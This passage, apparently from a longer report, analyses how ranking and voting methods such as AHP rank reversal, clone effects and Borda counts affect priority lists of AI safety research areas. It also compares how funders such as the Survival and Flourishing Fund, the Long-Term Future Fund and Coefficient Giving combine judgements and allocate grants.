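Decision analysts have argued about this since the 1980s, mainly over Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Its users compare options in pairs on each criterion, judging for example that one is three times as good as another. In its original form, the method converts these judgements into scores that add up to 1 on each criterion, then adds each option's weighted scores.

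Belton and Gear (1983) started the dispute with *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. According to *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004), they found that adding or deleting a copy of an existing option can reverse the order of others. In an invented example, area R is three times as good as area S on importance, S is 2.5 times as good as R on tractability, and the two criteria have equal weights.

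| Options on the list | R | S | Copy of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and S | 0.518 | 0.482 | – |
| R, S and an exact copy of R | 0.325 | 0.349 | 0.325 |

Adding the copy puts S ahead of R, although it gives no new information about either. Because the scores on each criterion must add up to 1, the copy lowers the scores of both areas. The reduction is proportionally larger on importance, where R is strong, than on tractability, where R is weak, so the criterion that favours R has less influence on the ranking.

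Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on its criterion instead of by the sum. R then gets 1.40 and S 1.33, with or without the copy. According to Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, Saaty and a colleague replied that the new method could also reverse ranks. Belton and Gear answered that it would not if users adjusted the weights to match, as their procedure required. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, went further and called the AHP's rankings arbitrary.

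Saaty's *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* defends some reversals as correct, using the example of a shopper who values both style and rareness. She prefers hat A to hat B by 0.6 to 0.4, but when the shop produces a second hat identical to A, B leads by 0.51 to 0.24. In Saaty's figures, the two hats are equally rare at first, but B is six times as rare as A after the copy appears, so A's score falls. The shopper's change of mind is reasonable, but it doesn't justify reversals caused by arithmetic alone.

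Another of Saaty's examples is closer to research funding. Susan is better than Jack at everything except computing, but a company values Jack more because it badly needs his computer skills. After it hires John, who also has computer skills, Susan becomes more valuable than Jack. Research areas can substitute for one another in the same way, so funding one may reduce the value of another. But Jack's value falls because the company hired John, and just listing John as a candidate would not have had that effect.

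Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, objects that scores derived from pairwise comparisons are only estimates, so examples that treat them as exact should not count as evidence. The warning about precision is fair, and a lead of 2.31 to 2.29 was always too small to rely on. But uncertainty about the scores doesn't explain why removing preference learning should favour agent foundations.

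In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, Saaty says that ranks may change when options are compared with one another, but should stay the same when options are rated one at a time against a standard. Critch and the IAPS respondents rated research areas on fixed scales, so on either side's view, dropping a weak area should not change the order of the rest.

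Multiplying scores prevents reversals caused by dividing all the scores on a criterion by the same number. Barzilai and Golany show in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices* that a multiplicative rule can prevent such reversals in the AHP. In the invented case, R's 3 to 1 advantage on importance outweighs S's 5 to 2 advantage on tractability, and the division leaves both ratios unchanged. Subtracting the lowest score first would change the ratios, so the order could still reverse. The IAPS promise score multiplies unadjusted averages, so an area's score does not depend on the rest of the list. The same would be true if the averages were added, and the two rules give nearly the same order in that survey.

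The AHP can also reverse ranks when the list stays the same. Mazurek and Calvo reanalysed part of a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared features of a planned space station. NASA counted "more important" as a ratio of 2. When Mazurek and Calvo changed the ratio to 6 for a subset of six features, the third and fourth features swapped places, although the astronauts' preferences had not changed. When they derived the scores from geometric means instead, the two features tied at every ratio they tried.

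### Splitting and merging areas

Dividing one area into several can change the result of a vote even if nobody's opinion changes. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer against Michelle when he was 12. He also nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to their 12 and 11.

If the organisers of the panel of nine split interpretability into two areas, and two of its four supporters choose each, theory now wins under plurality with three votes. The two interpretability areas and monitoring tie for last place with two votes each.

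The Borda count can have the opposite bias. Suppose instead that all nine experts rank the first half of interpretability directly above the second. Each ballot now gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The first half gets 17 points, monitoring 16, theory 13 and the second half 8. Interpretability has gained first place because the first half gets an extra point on every ballot for ranking above the second.

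Tideman calls options "clones" if no voter ranks any other option between them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone doesn't change whether one of the clones wins or whether any particular other option wins. Only two of the 13 established rules that Tideman examined were independent of clones. One was the alternative vote, which repeatedly eliminates the last-placed option and transfers its votes until an option has a majority. It still picks theory after interpretability is split. However, an option can lose under this rule because some voters moved it up their ballots.

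Tideman proposed the "ranked pairs" rule to avoid that flaw. It starts with the largest pairwise majority and works down, accepting each result unless it contradicts those already accepted. In the invented panel, it picks monitoring both before and after the split. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, added a tie-breaking method that makes the rule fully independent of clones.

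These rules protect first place but not a shortlist. If an area in the top ten is split into three equally good parts, all three may make the list and push out two other areas. A funder who gives every place the same amount would then triple the money for that work. In the IAPS survey, two multi-agent areas are in the top ten and a third is 11th. If the organisers had listed all three as one area, and it had scored near their average, mechanistic understanding of model reasoning would have moved from 12th into the top ten.

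Splitting also gives an area more chances to score well by luck. The promise score for a multi-agent area, based on six or seven raters, typically has a standard error of 1.4. If an area is split into three equally promising parts whose scores have independent errors of that size, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. That is more than twice the gap between 10th and 12th place. The advantage would be smaller if the same people rated all three parts, since their errors would probably be correlated.

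Limits on the number of choices create a similar problem for vote shares. In the Delphi study of AI risks, experts could name up to three top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) finished ahead of disinformation and influence (22.1%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%). If the two information risks had been a single category, it would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many experts chose both. Assuming everyone's other choices stayed the same, it would have come first unless more than about three-quarters of those who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation. But experts who had chosen both could then have named another concern, and some might have chosen weapons.

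Organisers could reduce this effect by using approval voting, in which experts mark every area they consider worth funding. Tideman notes that the number of identical options should not then affect whether they win, because a voter who approves of one can be expected to approve of all of them. For a shortlist, organisers would also need to group closely related areas before counting places, and they should publish the grouping so that readers can try a different one.

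## Are funders' portfolios more stable than rankings?

A funder can split its money between two areas with nearly equal scores, but a ranking has to put one above the other. A small change in the weights should therefore change a portfolio less than a ranking based on the same scores. How far this holds depends on how quickly returns diminish, how large each grant has to be and how much other funders already spend. The shares, overlaps and examples below are new calculations unless credited to a source.

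### Why a budget moves less than a ranking

Returns diminish when each extra dollar in an area does less good than the one before. The best plan is then to give each dollar to the area where it does the most good, and to stop shifting money when the next dollar would do equal good in every area.

Suppose a funder has $10 million to split between interpretability and monitoring, and returns are logarithmic. If an area with weight *w* receives *x* dollars, it produces *w* × ln(*x*) units of good, and the next dollar adds about *w*/*x*. The best split is the one where the next dollar would do equal good in either area, so *w*₁/*x*₁ = *w*₂/*x*₂, and each area's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight. The weights might come from a panel's scores or from how far the funder trusts competing views of the risk.

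With weights of 51% and 49%, interpretability gets $5.1 million and monitoring $4.9 million. If the weights change to 49% and 51%, the ranking reverses (Kendall's tau is −1), but only $200,000, or 2% of the budget, moves from interpretability to monitoring. A funder that uses the first pair of weights when the second is correct reduces the good it does by only as much as losing about $8,000 would.

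Critch's table shows the same effect on a longer list of ten areas. Lowering the weight on helpfulness from 1/3 to 1/4, with the other two weights kept equal to each other, puts agent foundations ahead of interpretability. But if a funder divided a budget among all ten areas in proportion to their totals, this change would move only 1.9% of the money.

That stability comes partly from spreading money over low-scoring areas. Even preference learning, which ranks last, would get about 4% of the budget. A funder that ignored the scores and gave every area the same amount would have a perfectly stable portfolio.

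### When small changes move a lot of money

Logarithmic returns diminish fairly quickly. If returns diminish more slowly, the leading area gets a larger share and the split becomes more sensitive to the weights. The table uses the same two areas, but the good done is *w* × *x*ᵃ in every row except the first. For those rows, the best split gives each area a share proportional to *w* to the power 1/(1 − *a*).

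| What doubling an area's money does to the good it produces | Best split at weights of 51/49 | Share of the budget that moves at 49/51 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed amount (logarithmic) | 51/49 | 2% |
| Multiplies it by 1.41 (*a* = 0.5) | 52/48 | 4% |
| Multiplies it by 1.87 (*a* = 0.9) | 60/40 | 20% |
| Multiplies it by 1.99 (*a* = 0.99) | 98/2 | 96% |
| Multiplies it by 2 (constant returns) | 100/0 | 100% |

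A minimum grant size can have the same effect as constant returns. If a funder has $1 million and the smallest useful project in each area costs $600,000, it can pay for only one, and a tiny change in the weights can change which one. The minimum matters less to a larger fund. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that its Alignment Project made grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025. The smallest is about 0.3% of the project's £15 million, but it would be half the budget of a donor with £100,000.

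Funders who support only the top few areas on a list also lose protection against changes in the ranking. If a funder divides its budget equally among the top four areas, a swap between fourth and fifth place moves a quarter of the budget.

A small funder's best portfolio can be sensitive to the weights when others already fund the same areas. Suppose others spend $20 million on each of the two areas, the funder has $10 million, and returns are logarithmic in total spending. With weights of 51% and 49%, the best totals are $25.5 million and $24.5 million, so the funder adds $5.5 million to one area and $4.5 million to the other. Reversing the weights moves $1 million, or 10% of its budget. With weights of 60% and 40%, it should put everything into the first area. Most donors to alignment research are small compared with the field, so their best portfolios may be nearly as sensitive as a ranking.

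### How funders combine judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, comes closest to the model above. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a procedure called the S-process, in which evaluators known as recommenders state how much they value each further dollar to each applicant. The procedure works roughly as follows:

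1. Each recommender enters a curve for every applicant they assess, showing how valuable the first dollar would be and how the value falls as the grant grows.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. An algorithm gives a small sum to the recommender whom Tallinn currently values most, and passes it to the applicant whom that recommender currently values most. It then updates the curves and repeats.
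5. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

An applicant with one strong supporter can therefore do well even if everyone else is indifferent. The fund says that its design favours these applicants and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. In 2025, for example, it recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio even though at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant.

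The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, averages its managers' scores instead. A principal investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold. The threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. *Our grantmaking process* describes the same method for the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, with a threshold likely to be between 2.5 and 3.

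Suppose three managers give one project 5, 4 and −1 and another project 3, 3 and 3. With a threshold of 2.9 on the average score, the first project fails at 2.67 and the second passes. The S-process would probably fund the first, because two managers are keen on it. If one manager lowered a score for the second project from 3 to 2, it would lose its whole grant under the averaging rule, whereas a similar change in the S-process would usually just make the grant smaller.

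Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, relies on fewer people per decision. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. *Build something important*, Coefficient Giving's list of projects it would like founders to start, also includes ideas that a single grantmaker has endorsed.

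The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a breakdown of its allocations by panel. Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Alignment Project don't appear to have published theirs by evaluator, so outsiders can't measure how much those three portfolios depend on who made the judgements.

### What changed when the panel changed

In both 2024 and 2025, the fund had a Main panel of six recommenders and two specialised panels of three, called Freedom and Fairness. It also calculated what a "synthetic mean recommender" would fund by averaging all 12 people's curves with equal influence.

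One way to compare two portfolios is to add up the smaller of each recipient's two percentage shares. The total, called portfolio overlap here, is 100% if the portfolios are identical and 0% if they have no recipient in common. The 2024 figures come from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Portfolios compared | Portfolio overlap | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|
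| Main and Freedom, 2024 | 11% | 0 |
| Main and Freedom, 2025 | 32% | 2 |
| Main and Fairness, 2025 | 10% | 0 |
| Freedom and Fairness, 2025 | 7% | 0 |
| Synthetic mean and the three panels combined, 2025 | 33% | 2 |
| Main, 2024 and 2025 | 31% | 4 |
| Freedom, 2024 and 2025 | 26% | 1 |
| Whole round, 2024 and 2025 | 36% | 2 |

The Main and Freedom panels each recommended about $14 million to $15 million in 2025, but they favoured very different organisations. The Freedom panel's largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for which the Main panel recommended $46,000. The Main panel recommended $1.25 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, while the Freedom panel recommended $26,000. The two panels' allocations overlapped by 32%, barely more than the 30% or so expected if the Freedom panel's amounts were shuffled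 at random among the 88 funded entries.

This comparison exaggerates the disagreement for three reasons. The panels had different mandates, although the fund reports that recommenders crossed these boundaries substantially in 2025. The list also leaves out applicants that every panel rejected, which are cases of agreement. Finally, once one panel has funded most of what an organisation can use, the other panels have less reason to give it more, so two panels with identical opinions could fund different organisations to avoid duplicating each other.

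The same problem affects the synthetic mean. Its largest recommendation was $676,000 for FAR AI, a research organisation that received $243,000 from the three panels combined. Averaging the curves may favour applicants that many people like moderately, or the mean may have filled a gap that the panels left. The published amounts don't show which explanation is right.

Comparing 2024 with 2025 gives a rough check on how much the choice of people mattered. All the named members of the Main panel were replaced, while both named members of the Freedom panel stayed. The Freedom panel's portfolio still changed slightly more, with an overlap of 26% between the two years, against 31% for the Main panel. It should have changed less if the choice of people were the main cause of instability. However, some recommenders were anonymous, so the Main panel may have changed less than it seems. The Freedom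 panel also had more than four times as much money to recommend in 2025, which alone could have changed its choices.

The recipients changed too. Organisations that had received nothing in the 2024 round got about 38% of the money in 2025. Some of these may not have applied in 2024, and some 2024 recipients may not have applied again.

Tallinn's trust in each panel also acts as a weight, and it shifted a great deal. The Freedom panel directed 17% of the recommended money in 2024 and 41% in 2025, well above the $2 million to $4 million the fund had expected. If each panel's 2025 percentages stayed fixed, moving 10% of the total budget from the Main panel to the Freedom panel would change only about 7% of the final portfolio. Splitting money between panels therefore limits the effect of small changes in how much a funder trusts each one, but it does little when the panels want different things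 or the applicants change.

These portfolios consist of organisations, and most of the grants are for general support. Two panels that ranked interpretability equally high would seem to disagree if they funded different interpretability groups. Many recipients also work on policy, journalism or biosecurity, so the figures cannot serve as a ranking of alignment research areas.

### Topics that more than one funder supports

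Funders' lists of research areas avoid that problem, but they rarely state how much money each area will get. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) sorts its 21 areas into three tiers: eight favourites, ten ordinary ones and three for which applicants face a high bar. It does not set a budget for each area.

The Alignment Project seeks ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and ways to design systems that don't attempt them. Many questions in its agenda, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, concern scalable oversight and debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge. The agenda also covers AI control. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* calls the agenda surprisingly theoretical and broad because it extends to information theory, game theory and cognitive science. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*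 also mentions interpretability.

Four other funders make a wider comparison possible. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names projects that its fund has chosen. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders' public information, summarises the interests of the OpenAI Foundation and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic. At least seven broad topics appear under two or more of the six funders:

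| Topic | Funders that list it or pay for it |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | Open Philanthropy, Thinking Machines, AI Safety Fund |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI Foundation, Thinking Machines, AI Safety Fund |
| AI control | Open Philanthropy, Alignment Project |
| Scalable oversight, including debate | Open Philanthropy, Alignment Project |
| Interpretability | Open Philanthropy, Alignment Project |
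| How and when alignment fails | Open Philanthropy, Thinking Machines |
| Interactions between AI systems | Macroscopic, AI Safety Fund |

The count depends on how broadly one defines a topic. Interpretability is one row here, but Open Philanthropy divides its work on model transparency into seven areas, and two funders who both support "interpretability" may mean different areas. The count is also a minimum, since several of these lists are openly incomplete. Thinking Machines calls its list "non-exhaustive on purpose".

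Funders share people and money, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK institute when it launched the Alignment Project. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation he leads. Funders also finance one another. The 2024 Survival and Flourishing Fund round recommended about $1.1 million for three other grantmakers: the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Manifund.

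A ranking by the listed funders' total spending would mostly reflect one organisation's choices, because Coefficient Giving supplied over 70% of the money they gave in 2025, according to the *Bulletin*'s estimates.

### Why spending is weak evidence of priorities

A funder can consider an area the most important and still give it nothing. Suppose it gives interpretability a weight of 60% and monitoring 40%, but others already spend $36 million on interpretability and only $4 million on monitoring. With logarithmic returns, a funder with $10 million should give all of it to monitoring, so anyone who inferred its priorities from its grants would get them backwards.

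Some funders choose areas that they think others neglect. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, Hilton (2025) explains that the project deliberately focused on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on basic problems that "no one owns". A funder that lists an area thinks it needs more money or people, but it may leave an area out only because someone else is funding it.

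Some arrangements make one funder's spending depend on another's. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a platform built on S-process technology, where funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each gives in that round. If one gives $3 million and another $1 million, they pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project, even if the smaller funder values it more. Similarly, the Survival and Flourishing Fund pays its matching pledges only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted these pledges got a boost in the 2025 allocation, and the pledges made up 87% of the $1.6 million recommended for MIRI.

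Spending also depends on who applies and whom the grantmakers know. Open Philanthropy warned that its 21 areas were biased towards those its evaluators knew well and were not meant as a list of the most important ones. An area may receive little money because it has few researchers to fund, which is a reason to train more of them rather than a sign that the work matters less.

The size of a grant partly reflects the cost of the work. Coefficient Giving encourages strong grantees to plan larger budgets for computing and salaries, so research that needs large experiments will take more money than theory of equal value. A single funding decision can also dominate a year's spending in a research area. Resolution's $160 million is nearly as much as the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024.

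Coefficient Giving also reports that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its impact. It expected to commit over $1 billion in those fields in 2026, but an area with no experienced grantmaker could still be underfunded. The next dollar would then be more valuable in some areas than in others, so we could not infer the funder's weights from its funding shares, even if returns are logarithmic.

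The curves that recommenders enter in the S-process would be better evidence than the grants, because they record how much each recommender valued every additional dollar to an applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allows recommenders to publish their own curves if they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. With several recommenders' curves, an analyst could rerun the allocation without one recommender, or with different levels of trust in each, and measure how much money moved between applicants.
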